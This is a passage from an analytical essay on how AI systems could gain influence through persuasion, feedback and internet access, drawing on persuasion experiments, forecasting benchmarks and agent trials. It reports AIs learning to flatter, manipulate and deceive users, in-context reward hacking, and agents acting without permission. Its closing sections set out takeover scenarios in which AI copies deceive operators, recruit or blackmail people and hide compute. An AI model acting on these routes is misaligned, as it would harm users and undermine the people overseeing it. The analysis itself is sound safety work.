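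The insiders could slow down and give people information at a rate people could absorb. But human brains have limited capacity, and Hutter thinks even a direct connection to a computer would not remove the limit. Someone who reads 250 words a minute for eight hours gets through 120,000 words, however many the data centre has written that day. The people who review Claude's code at Anthropic already face a mild version of this problem. A system that had to persuade people with explanations they understood could gain influence only as fast as they could read, while one with write access could act without waiting for them.

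## Persuading people: larger models against feedback from conversations

An AI that can only talk can still gain influence by changing what people believe or do. Persuasion is also a good test of whether influence comes from computing power or from feedback, because researchers can vary the two separately. They can use a larger model, or use records of how people reacted to earlier conversations, and measure how much each change shifts opinions.

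Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues ran the largest test of this kind, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025). Several of them work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems.

### How the 2025 experiments worked

The team ran three experiments between December 2024 and May 2025 with 76,977 UK adults recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies.

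1. The software picked one of 707 political issues, from a set balanced between left and right. The participant rated their agreement with three statements about it on a scale from 0 to 100.
2. One of 19 language models argued for a fixed position in a text chat. The average chat had 7 turns and lasted 9 minutes.
3. The participant rated the same statements again.

A control group rated the statements but had no persuasive conversation. The persuasive effect is the difference in average final ratings between people who had a conversation and the control group, adjusted for their initial ratings. It averaged 9.4 percentage points across all the conditions.

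A chat with GPT-4o moved people 2.9 points further than a 200-word message by the same model, and for GPT-4.5 the difference was 3.6 points. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025), a much smaller study, had found no clear advantage for interaction. About two fifths of the effect of a chat with GPT-4o remained a month later.

### The gain from ten times more computing power

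Across 17 models without special training in persuasion, a tenfold increase in training compute was associated with a gain of 1.59 points. But the models differed in more than size, because companies train their own models in different and mostly secret ways. When Hackenburg and colleagues gave open models identical chat training, the gain per tenfold increase was 1.83 points. Among the models that companies had trained themselves, size made no reliable difference.

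OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinions by 11.8 points and its August 2024 version by 8.6, although the two were probably the same size. In a direct comparison, the newer version led by 3.5 points. It also beat GPT-4.5 (10.5) and Grok-3 (9.1), which were probably much larger. If the overall trend held, a model trained with a hundred times the compute of the largest models of the day would move opinions by only 3.2 points more.

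Model size may matter even less for messages that people read without replying. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) found in *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* that gains in persuasiveness shrank sharply as models grew.

### The gain from measured changes of mind

To test feedback, the team used 56,283 earlier conversations in which GPT-4o had tried to persuade a participant whose opinion was recorded before and after. They trained a reward model to predict, from a conversation so far, how much the person's opinion would change. In new conversations, the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies at each turn, and the software sent the one the reward model scored highest.

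The team tried this on two versions of Meta's open model Llama, one with 8 billion parameters and one with 405 billion. It added 2.32 points on average. The small model's effect rose from about 6 points to about 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The large Llama had used about 50 times as much training compute as the small one, and by the overall trend that much extra compute would add about 2.7 points. Using the 56,283 recorded reactions therefore improved the small model roughly as much as 50 times more training compute would have.

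| Change | Gain (points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times more training compute | 1.59 |
| Reward model, on the two Llama models | 2.32 |
| Reward model, on companies' own models | 0.63 |
| Copying the most persuasive earlier conversations | 0.26 |
| Instructing the model to use facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Giving the model information about the person | 0.43 |

The 0.26-point gain from copying successful conversations could easily be chance. Copying may have worked poorly because some of the participants were easy to persuade, so their conversations taught the model nothing useful. The reward model had access to failures as well as successes, so it could learn which replies made a difference.

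Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that people with few computers could build highly persuasive systems. But their reward model was a version of GPT-4o, so a much larger model chose which of the small Llama's replies to send. Writing 12 replies and sending one also takes 12 times as much computing per turn. The experiment shows that feedback is valuable, but not that someone could get the same gain with only a laptop.

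Feedback helped the companies' own models much less. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models write more consistent replies, so the reward model has less to choose between. These models may also have learned something about pleasing and convincing people from the ratings used in their ordinary training. Newer models from different companies still differ in how persuasive they are. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people and found that they were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive and xAI's Grok the least.

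Some models received the participant's age, politics, initial opinion and reasons for it, but surprisingly, no method of using this information increased persuasion by more than one point. An AI that can read somebody's personal data might therefore gain less from it than people fear, at least in a single political conversation with a stranger.

### More claims, and more false ones

Hackenburg and colleagues gave the models eight different sets of instructions. Telling them to provide facts and evidence worked best, while telling them to appeal to the person's moral values worked worse than telling them to be as persuasive as possible. Each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. When told to use facts, the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions.

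Many of these extra claims were false. The team used a language model with web search to check 466,769 claims, after confirming that its ratings closely matched those of professional fact-checkers. It rated 81% of the claims as more accurate than not. For the newer GPT-4o, the share was 62% when it was instructed to use facts, compared with 78% under other instructions. Using the reward model also reduced the two Llama models' accuracy by 2.2 percentage points. The most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions had an effect of 15.9 points, and almost 30% of their claims were inaccurate.

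The false claims seem to be a side effect of making so many claims. When the team told the large Llama to invent facts, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. This is only partly reassuring, because the reward model learned to predict changes of mind, so it rewards a false claim that changes someone's mind as much as a true one. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (*Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, 2026) asked a GPT-4o variant without its usual safeguards to argue for or against conspiracy theories with people who were unsure about them. It was as good at strengthening their belief as at weakening it.

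### AI against expert persuaders

A model can become more persuasive and still be worse at persuading than a skilled person. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues compared models with skilled people directly in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, first published in June 2026. They ran four experiments, with methods registered in advance, that included 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. In the first three, participants again rated their agreement with a political position before and after a text conversation. They did not know whether their partner was a person or one of several leading models, including versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. The control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

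The human persuaders had good reason to try hard. In most groups, the best could win up to £1,000, and some persuaders also earned a bonus for each conversation, based on how they did relative to the AI. The debaters chose the issues themselves and had about eight hours of paid research time.

| Human persuaders | Who they were | Effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 Prolific workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
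| Selected laypeople | 87 top performers in a tournament of 1,154 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 from a UK fundraising firm | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 people who had reached at least the semi-final of a major international competition | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Coached debaters | 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The first four leads compare each group with the AI's average over all three experiments, and the last uses only the experiment that the coached debaters took part in. In that experiment, the debaters trailed the AI by 6.0 points before coaching. The team also estimated each human persuader's effect separately, and none of the 318 estimates was higher than the AI's average.

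The coaching gave the debaters a lot of feedback over two four-hour sessions. They could talk to the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, find out how far each of their own conversations had moved the other person, and see what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they made 54% more checkable claims per conversation, but their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point, which could be chance.

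### Slowing the AI to human pace

The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds to write, while the AI's averaged 294 words and began in under a second. To find out how much this mattered, the team instructed the AI to write about 51 words per reply and made it wait about 92 seconds before sending each one. Its estimated lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points, with an uncertainty range of about 1.7 points either way. Checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12.

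So the AI's advantage over the best human persuaders came mainly from how much it could say. This supports Stafford's argument in *Language models are persuasive*, based on earlier studies, that language models matter because they make conversation available on a large scale, not because of superhuman skill. Even when slowed, though, the AI matched people who had years of competitive experience and had practised on the same issues.

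More computing power lets an AI write faster, but reading speed limits how much that helps. Six replies of 294 words come to about 1,760 words, which take seven minutes to read at 250 words a minute. The typical conversation lasted 14 minutes, enough to read 3,500 words if the person did nothing else, so an infinitely fast AI could at most double what it told them. Across the different groups of human and AI persuaders, each doubling of the number of claims added about the same amount to the effect. Going from 12 claims to 37 added 4.2 points, so going from 37 to 74 would add about 2.6 if the pattern continued.

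In these experiments, therefore, feedback showed that using facts worked best, and computing power gave the AI the speed to apply that strategy more fully than people could. The AI did not learn from results during the 2026 study, but its instructions to use facts came from the 2025 study, which had compared strategies across tens of thousands of conversations. The debaters got the feedback too, but couldn't type fast enough to make much use of it.

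The comparison was somewhat unfair to people. The chat software did not let anyone paste in prepared text, and the human persuaders couldn't start typing until their partner had replied. All the conversations were written exchanges between strangers. A doctor, an old friend, or a salesman who could see the other person's face might do better than the AI.

### Donations, and what remained months later

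The fourth experiment measured donations of real money instead of opinions on a scale. Claude Opus 4.6 and 18 canvassers each tried to persuade people to give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. Compared with the control group, the average participant gave 21.3p more after talking to the AI and 6.6p more after talking to a canvasser, a difference of 14.7p. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 462*, a newsletter by one of Anthropic's founders, quotes a gap of 10.8p from an earlier version of the study.

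In September 2026 the team contacted the participants again. Among the 2,782 who answered the political questions a second time, five to ten months after their conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The participants in the donation experiment received another £1 after about four and a half months, and by then neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

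A single conversation therefore gives an AI little lasting influence over someone's opinions, though a few points could still matter in a close election. To have a lasting effect, an AI would probably have to keep talking to the same people, and nobody has tested whether the effects of repeated conversations add up. People would also have to keep reading, and both teams point out that they paid participants for conversations that many people would avoid or abandon in ordinary life.

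### When the feedback is approval

Companies that run chatbots have repeated contact with the same people, and many collect reactions after every answer. These reactions usually show whether someone liked the answer, not whether it was true or helped them.

Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models to maximise positive feedback from simulated users in several everyday settings. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2% of the simulated users were vulnerable to such tactics, the models learned to recognise and manipulate them while treating everybody else properly. That makes the behaviour hard to find, because a tester who read 50 randomly chosen conversations would have a 36% chance of seeing none with a vulnerable user. Since the users were simulated, the experiment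 shows that this kind of training can produce manipulation and deception, but not how often it does so with real people.

A model can also adapt to reactions without further training if the software around it stores the results. *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (Pan, Jones and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent tasked with increasing engagement on Twitter. The agent rereads its earlier posts and makes the next ones more controversial, which increases both engagement and toxicity. Pan and colleagues point out that testing a model on a fixed set of questions would miss this, because the harm develops over several rounds of posting and reacting.

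Something similar to Williams and Carroll's result happened to a real product when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version tried to please users by flattering them, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

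According to OpenAI's explanation, quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, the company had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and this weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. Suppose, for example, that an honest answer scores 8 on the main signal and 5 on users' ratings, while a flattering one scores 6 and 9. If the main signal has a weight of 90%, the honest answer scores higher overall, 7.7 to 6.3. If its weight falls to 60%, the flattering answer scores higher, 7.2 to 6.8, and training will push the model towards flattery even though the scores on both signals are unchanged.

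*The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that some testers warned OpenAI the model seemed slightly "off". But when OpenAI showed the old and new versions to different groups of users, the new one did well, and the company released it. That test had the same weakness as the training, since it also measured users' immediate reactions. More computing power would not have corrected the mistake, and might have made the model better at winning approval.

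Users may not correct a model's flattery. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that 11 leading models approved of users' actions about 50% more often than other people did. In its experiments, participants who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering AI became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers as better and trusted it more. A company that trained its model on those ratings would teach it to flatter users more.

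### Persuading people against their own interest

People give up very little when they change a political opinion or donate £1. In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor made a forecast about a harder task, persuading people to act against their own self-interest. They predicted that AI would not be able to do meaningfully better at this than trained people, particularly if those people worked in teams and had simple automated tools. They think human persuaders are already close to the limit of what is possible, because much of how people respond is unpredictable. They accept that machines are faster than people but think speed is irrelevant to most tasks.

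Narayanan and Kapoor also criticised earlier tests of AI persuasion. Some tests only asked people whether they believed a claim. Others asked people to donate a £20 bonus to charity, which Narayanan and Kapoor consider weak evidence because people often give to charity anyway.

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to their essay, argues that events are already proving the forecast wrong. It cites an experiment in which GPT-4 was usually more persuasive than human opponents in one-to-one debates when it had personal information about the people it was debating (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025, *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*). The reply also mentions suicides linked to chatbots, including that of a fourteen-year-old, and a man whom a chatbot may have encouraged before he tried to kill Queen Elizabeth II.

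The debates are poor evidence against the forecast, since the human opponents were not trained persuaders and nobody had to act against their own interest. The deaths are much closer to what Narayanan and Kapoor had in mind, because no action does more harm to the person who takes it. But it is hard to tell from individual cases how much the chatbot contributed, or whether a person in its place would have had the same effect. The forecast is about whether AI persuades better than trained people, and people have also talked others into terrible things.

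Hackenburg and colleagues' two studies don't settle the question either. The 2025 study measured only opinions and did not compare AI with people. The 2026 study did compare AI with trained people, and it weakens part of Narayanan and Kapoor's reasoning because speed mattered a great deal in written persuasion. But the human persuaders worked alone and without tools. A team that divided up the research and pasted in prepared paragraphs might have kept up with the AI. The donation of up to £1 has the same weakness as the £20 bonus, on a smaller scale.

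The condition about self-interest may also make the forecast less reassuring than it sounds. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* argues that trusting a capable AI will usually be in a person's interest, so we shouldn't imagine the AI as a salesman pushing something people don't want. The danger is that people won't notice when its advice is wrong. Suppose a company's AI correctly recommends 200 suppliers in a row and then recommends one that will cheat the company. The manager who approves the payment believes it is a good decision, so the AI never has to overcome their self-interest.

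The 2026 study suggests that people would struggle to notice false claims. Participants' sense that their partner had "lied or made things up" was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were false. However, participants had 15 minutes and little reason to check, whereas a manager spending the company's money has more time and more reason to do so.

To test the forecast as Narayanan and Kapoor stated it, researchers would have to compare an AI with teams of trained people with tools, as each tries to talk participants into a choice that leaves them worse off, such as risking their own money on a bad contract. An ethics committee would probably allow only small losses, so researchers could not learn from the experiment what happens when the stakes are high.

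## Language models and agents connected to the internet

The chatbots in the persuasion experiments could affect the world only through what people read on a screen. Many models can now also search the web, run programs, send email and spend money. Researchers can measure, at least roughly, how much read access and write access each add.

### What a connection adds on hard questions

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of about 2,500 very hard questions that specialists in many fields wrote for AI models. Google reported that Gemini 3 Pro, its leading model in late 2025, answered 37.5% correctly on its own and 45.8% with web search and the ability to run code. Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, were 40.0% and 53.1%. Most of what these models could do on the exam therefore came from training. Both comparisons add search and code together, so some of the gain may come from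 code, which can help with a long calculation without bringing in outside information. Some of the exam's answers are also online, so a model with search might find an answer rather than work it out.

OpenAI's BrowseComp, from April 2025, tests search more directly. Its 1,266 questions have short answers that are easy to check but very hard to find. GPT-4o scored 0.6% without the web and 1.9% with it. Deep Research, an OpenAI agent trained to search persistently, scored 51.5%, while people with web access and a two-hour limit solved about 29%. GPT-4o and Deep Research could read the same web, but access helped GPT-4o little because it searched badly.

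### Forecasting with and without the news

Questions about the future test read access better, because the answer is not yet in any archive. *Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replayed 230 events from Polymarket, a prediction market where people bet on outcomes. All the events began and ended between March and June 2026, after the 12 tested models had finished training. The models forecast each event on several dates while it was open, either from memory or with three tools for searching 18.8 million dated news articles, opening articles and running Python code. They could see only articles dated up to the day of the forecast.

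Ye and colleagues scored the forecasts with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the forecast and the result. If a model gives three candidates 60%, 30% and 10% and the first one wins, it scores 0.4² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.26. A perfect forecast scores 0, and one that gives 100% to a losing candidate scores 2.

| Forecaster | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.650 | 0.554 |
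| GPT-5.5 | 0.698 | 0.564 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.725 | 0.589 |
| GLM-5 | 0.731 | 0.625 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.805 | 0.655 |
| Equal chances for every outcome | 0.771 | 0.771 |
| Market prices | 0.498 | 0.498 |

All 12 models made better forecasts with tools. Without tools, four did worse than they would have by giving every outcome an equal chance. GLM-5, an open model, beat GPT-5.6 Sol when only GLM-5 had tools, so access to tools made up for a considerable gap in ability. But Ye and colleagues kept only events that their news archive covered well, so tools would probably help less on a typical question.

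The study did not test search without Python, but the change over time suggests that the news mattered. Forecasts from memory stayed near 0.769 throughout an event. Forecasts with tools improved from 0.670 in the first third to 0.606 in the last, and they improved about ten times as much between dates with a lot of new evidence as between dates with little. Python can't supply last week's news, so the later improvement must have come from the articles, though some of the earlier gain could have come from Python.

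Models can also learn to use the internet better. A small model with the same tools scored 0.924, worse than if it had given every outcome equal chances. Ye and colleagues then trained it on records of a larger model researching earlier events. Its score improved to 0.749, and it used its tools 3.7 times per forecast instead of 1.4. Letting models carry notes from one date to the next was less useful. It cut the cost of the five proprietary models by 8% to 33%, but only six of the 12 models made better forecasts.

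*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) isolated the effect of search more cleanly. It comes from a research laboratory at the investment firm Bridgewater, which has an obvious interest in forecasting. The researchers used yes-or-no questions from ForecastBench, a public test, and a simpler Brier score, the squared difference between the probability of "yes" and the result. Lower scores are better, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25. A model without search scored 0.123. Three fixed searches with a weaker search service barely changed that, at 0.122, but a model that chose its own searches, using a better service, scored 0.114. On the 76 questions from prediction markets, search cut the score from 0.116 to 0.085.

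Alur and colleagues think this explains why earlier studies had found no benefit from search. Some had used fixed searches, and some had given the model the market price, which summarises much of the news. On the 76 market questions, giving a model only the price closed 42% of the gap between a model without search and one with it. A price in whole cents from 1 to 99 contains less than seven bits, so even a tiny channel can be very valuable if other people have already gathered and assessed the information.

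Tests on past events can exaggerate the value of search, because an article that seems old may have been updated after the event. Alur and colleagues estimated that about 1.65% of their search results contained information from after the intended date.

News can also make forecasts worse. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) found that news sometimes led models to rely on rumours, give too much weight to recent events or misread the question. In *The Corroboration Illusion* (2026), a small model answered 500 questions about events, 15% of which happened. It gave an average probability of 33% without news and 49% with it, and its score worsened from 0.159 to 0.250. Answering 15% every time would have scored 0.127. News articles are usually about things that might happen, which may be why reading them raised the model's probabilities. The paper mainly studies an attack in which somebody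 plants false articles for a forecasting system to find, so an agent's read access also gives other people a way to influence it.

### A 2025 prediction about predicting

In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor made the same prediction about forecasting geopolitical events, such as elections, as they did about persuasion. They thought trained people, especially in teams, were already close to the limit here too. They admitted the prediction was imprecise because they had not settled how much to allow for small human faults such as poor calibration (being too confident or not confident enough).

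AI forecasters have improved very quickly since then. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a score of 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5, and 0.081 for superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records (lower is better). It projected that AI would catch up in late 2026. In February 2026, the forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) also found that people were ahead, and projected that AI could pass its professional forecasters by mid-2027. In a survey from the same month, quoted in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the superforecasters' benchmark by 2028.

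In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. One of them, from Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions from prediction markets. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest open to people and machines, on 5 September, and other AIs came second and fifth. The winner's developer had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it.

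Many AI forecasting systems are ordinary language models inside software that guides their research. In an example from Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, one system was asked whether Americans would catch half as many colds by 2040. It read 16 websites within two minutes and, after five minutes, put the chance at 7%. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*, by a forecaster who has worked with an AI forecasting company, describes speed as AI's main advantage. He estimates that a model can do a week of his research in half an hour, and gives the example of an agent that read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. He adds that agents still can't read some web pages that people can.

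Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the claim of parity. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a stake in the answer, but its objections are reasonable. The superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, and the comparison with today's AI relies on a statistical extrapolation. They worked largely alone, although teams usually do better. Few of the questions concern the kind of geopolitical judgement that governments pay for. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was shown, so it may have been copying them. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges the problem with the old predictions and planned to collect new ones in autumn 2026.

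The prediction looks much shakier than it did in 2025, but the critic in *AI is Not Normal Technology* goes too far in counting it among those that events have falsified or soon will. Matching individual superforecasters on mixed questions is not the same as having a meaningful lead over teams on geopolitics. Prediction markets also still beat every model that Ye and colleagues tested, so those models had not reached the limit of what anyone could know.

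Successful bets on prediction markets are harder to interpret. Hindustan Times reports that a developer at Preseen, a forecasting company, turned $35 into $1.94 million, about 55,000 times as much, on the market Kalshi in seven months. A trader who made only fair bets would have at most a one in 55,000 chance of doing this, but with enough traders, a few would do it by luck. If the gains came from skill, they show how quickly an agent with an account could turn what it reads into money.

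An agent that wants influence needs to predict the effects of its own actions. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that about a year earlier AI did much worse on conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock-market crash. Even a correct answer might only reflect a shared cause, as with bicycle thefts and lock prices, rather than an effect of one thing on the other. Researchers are still working on a better test of whether AI can predict effects.

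### Tools that let agents act

Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, measured how many tools let agents do more than read. Stein, who works at the UK AI Security Institute, collected 177,436 tools that developers had published between November 2024 and February 2026. All of them use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to other software. A language model sorted the tools into three classes:

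- Perception tools read data, for example by searching the web.
- Reasoning tools analyse data or help the agent plan.
- Action tools change something outside the model, for example by editing a file, sending an email or steering a drone.

Fourteen people with advanced degrees in machine learning each checked 100 of the model's classifications and agreed with 81%. Of the tools, 51% were for perception, 13% for reasoning and 36% for action, but action tools' share of monthly downloads rose from 27% to 65% over the 16 months. Among tools from registered companies, that share rose from 21% to 71%. Most of this growth came from general-purpose tools that can operate a web browser or a whole computer.

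Total monthly downloads also grew, from about 80,000 in January 2025 to 14 million in February 2026. But Stein had download figures for only about a fifth of the packages, and treated each download as one use of every tool inside. Many of the downloads may be developers trying things out, and private tools aren't counted. The classification is also broad, since an agent that edits a file on its user's laptop is using an action tool, even though nobody else may notice the change. About 90% of the downloads were for software development and other computing work.

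Payments are a clearer example of agents influencing the outside world. The number of packages that can make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. AI coding agents also help write the tools. Of the packages that appeared in February 2026, 62% showed signs of AI help, up from 6% in January 2025. People still decide what to publish, but writing a new tool now takes much less work.

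### The AI Village

Two long public trials show what agents have done with internet access. In April 2025 the organisation Sage started the AI Village, in which several language models each have their own computer with internet access and share a group chat. Sage gives them a goal, and the public can watch. At first, viewers could also talk to the agents.

The first goal was to raise money for charity. Over about a month, four agents chose a charity, set up a donation page and a social media account, and raised about $2,000, mostly for Helen Keller International. That is a modest sum given the attention the project attracted for being run by AI, and some donors probably gave as much to support the experiment as to support the charity.

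The agents' next goal was to write an interactive story and get 100 people to attend a live performance. In June 2025, 23 people came to a park in San Francisco, where a human volunteer hosted the event. The agents had lost a lot of time looking for a mailing list that one of them had made up. They also had trouble with ordinary websites, misreading screens and failing tests meant to keep bots out. People helped them past some of these obstacles.

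The Village improved mostly because Sage replaced older models with newer ones. The agents could write notes to themselves, but an invented fact in the notes could mislead them for days. Sage also changed the rules after complaints. On Christmas Day 2025 an agent sent the well-known programmer Rob Pike an unsolicited thank-you email, which made him furious. Sage then told the agents not to send unsolicited emails.

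### Project Vend

In spring 2025 Anthropic let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, could search the web, set prices, keep notes, email for help and talk to customers on the office messaging system. Staff from Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, restocked the fridge and secretly posed as the wholesalers.

Claudius found suppliers for unusual requests but ran the shop badly. It did not take a customer's offer of $100 for a pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online. It told customers to pay into an account that did not exist. It bought metal cubes as a novelty and sold them at a loss. The value of the business fell from about $1,000 to less than $800.

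Claudius received plenty of feedback but didn't reliably learn from it. An employee pointed out that a staff discount made little sense when almost all the customers were staff. Claudius agreed and announced that it would end the discounts, but despite its notes, it was offering them again within days.

In the second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, the developers used newer models, gave Claudius better records of what its stock had cost, and made it check prices and delivery times before promising anything. They also added a second agent as its manager. The shop expanded to New York and London, and weekly losses became rare. Anthropic thought the fixed procedures had helped more than the manager, which often approved the generous treatment of customers it was supposed to prevent.

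People had therefore studied the feedback from the first phase and used it to improve the second. An AI system can still learn from the world this way, but here it took months and depended on people who wanted the shop to succeed. When the *Wall Street Journal* tried a version of the shop in its newsroom, reporters talked the agent into giving away stock, including a games console, and the shop ended up more than $1,000 in the red.

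### Hundreds of millions of remote workers

Karnofsky's 2022 argument is about AI more capable than the agent that lost money on soft drinks. He considers systems that can do anything a skilled person can do while working remotely from a computer. He sets aside why they might turn against people and asks whether they could win if they did. His answer doesn't assume that they are smarter than humans.

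Training a model takes far more calculation than running it. If training takes 10³⁰ calculations and running one copy takes 10¹⁴ a second, one copy needs about 3.2 × 10²¹ calculations a year, since a year has about 3.2 × 10⁷ seconds. The computing power that trained the model could then run about 300 million copies for a year. Karnofsky, using estimates by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, also arrives at several hundred million copies, or 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money, rent more computers and look for ways to run more copies on each computer.

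People could shut down the data centres, so the AIs would need somewhere safe to run. Karnofsky suggests that they could recruit people through payment, threats or promises, and have them buy property and servers in their own names. They might also deceive the company that runs them into thinking its computers were doing useful work. From there they could make money, develop weapons and break into other computer systems. He expects most of them to behave well until they have a good chance of winning, as people planning a revolution often do. He thinks having companies run competing AIs won't protect people as long as the AIs are willing to cooperate.

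The argument treats computing power as a workforce, which would also have far more contact with the world than a single agent. Three hundred million copies reading the same web would mostly learn the same things. But if each copy could write to a different person and see the reply, the copies could run an enormous number of experiments at once and share the results. How much they learned would depend partly on how many accounts they could open.

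### People and machines as an AI's hands

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a related case in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), though for an AI far more capable than any person. Yudkowsky had already claimed that a medium-bandwidth channel would be enough for such an AI. A page of the book's online supplement, *How will AIs be able to affect us if they’re digital?*, compares an AI on its owner's servers to crime bosses who ran their businesses from prison. The AI could get people's help by paying, blackmailing, tricking or simply asking them. It could also take over robots, which will be more numerous the longer AI takes to become very capable. It might need only a couple of assistants with access to a biology laboratory.

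The supplement's real examples include the AI Village's story event and a Halloween parade that did not exist but drew hundreds of people. The parade is weak evidence, since people ran the website that published the listing, and nobody checked it. The case of GPT-4o is more striking. When OpenAI replaced the model in August 2025, so many users objected that the company restored paying customers' access within days. Users had become loyal because the model flattered them, though it had no plan to win their loyalty. But OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT again in February 2026, so their loyalty did not protect it for long.

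These examples show that people will do things because of a computer program, as the persuasion experiments also suggest. They don't show that people would keep helping once they understood they were working for a hostile AI. But human criminals find accomplices, and an AI could divide a task so that none of the people involved saw its purpose.

### Hardware, identity checks and people's response

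Karnofsky's AIs would need a lot of physical equipment. Suppose one chip can do 10¹⁵ calculations a second and uses a kilowatt, including cooling. It could run ten of the copies in the example, so 300 million copies would need 30 gigawatts, which is about as much electricity as Britain uses on average and too much to hide. A secret site with 10,000 chips could run 100,000 copies on 10 megawatts, which a large factory might use. Those copies would be a formidable organisation but would not outnumber humanity. More efficient programs and chips would raise the number of copies, and Karnofsky expects the AIs to work on both. The AIs would also need people to repair the chips and keep the power on until robots could do it.

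Identity checks are another obstacle. Banks, server companies and many websites ask customers to prove who they are, and even simple bot tests caused trouble in the AI Village. Stein suggests that developers and regulators could require a person to authorise large transfers, and mentions proposals for agents to carry their own identification. These checks limit how many accounts an agent can open without help, but they are less useful against an agent that pays somebody to open an account or works inside a company that has already given it one.

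Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to keep control by limiting what AI systems can reach. They would apply "least privilege", a computer security principle that gives each system only the access its task requires. They also want monitoring, automatic cut-offs and actions that people can reverse. They don't want a person to approve every decision, because that person would soon approve them without checking. Stein's findings suggest that least privilege is becoming harder to apply. A tool that only transfers cryptocurrency is easy to allow or forbid, but a browser can download both necessary files and harmful software. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that agents under test had acted on outside systems without permission, so agents don't always stay within the limits developers intend.

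People can also respond after something goes wrong, as Sage did by changing its agents' instructions and Anthropic did by rebuilding its shop. In both cases the damage was small and easy to see, and the agents did not try to hide it. Karnofsky's scenario assumes that the AIs would wait and conceal their actions, so people would have much less to respond to.
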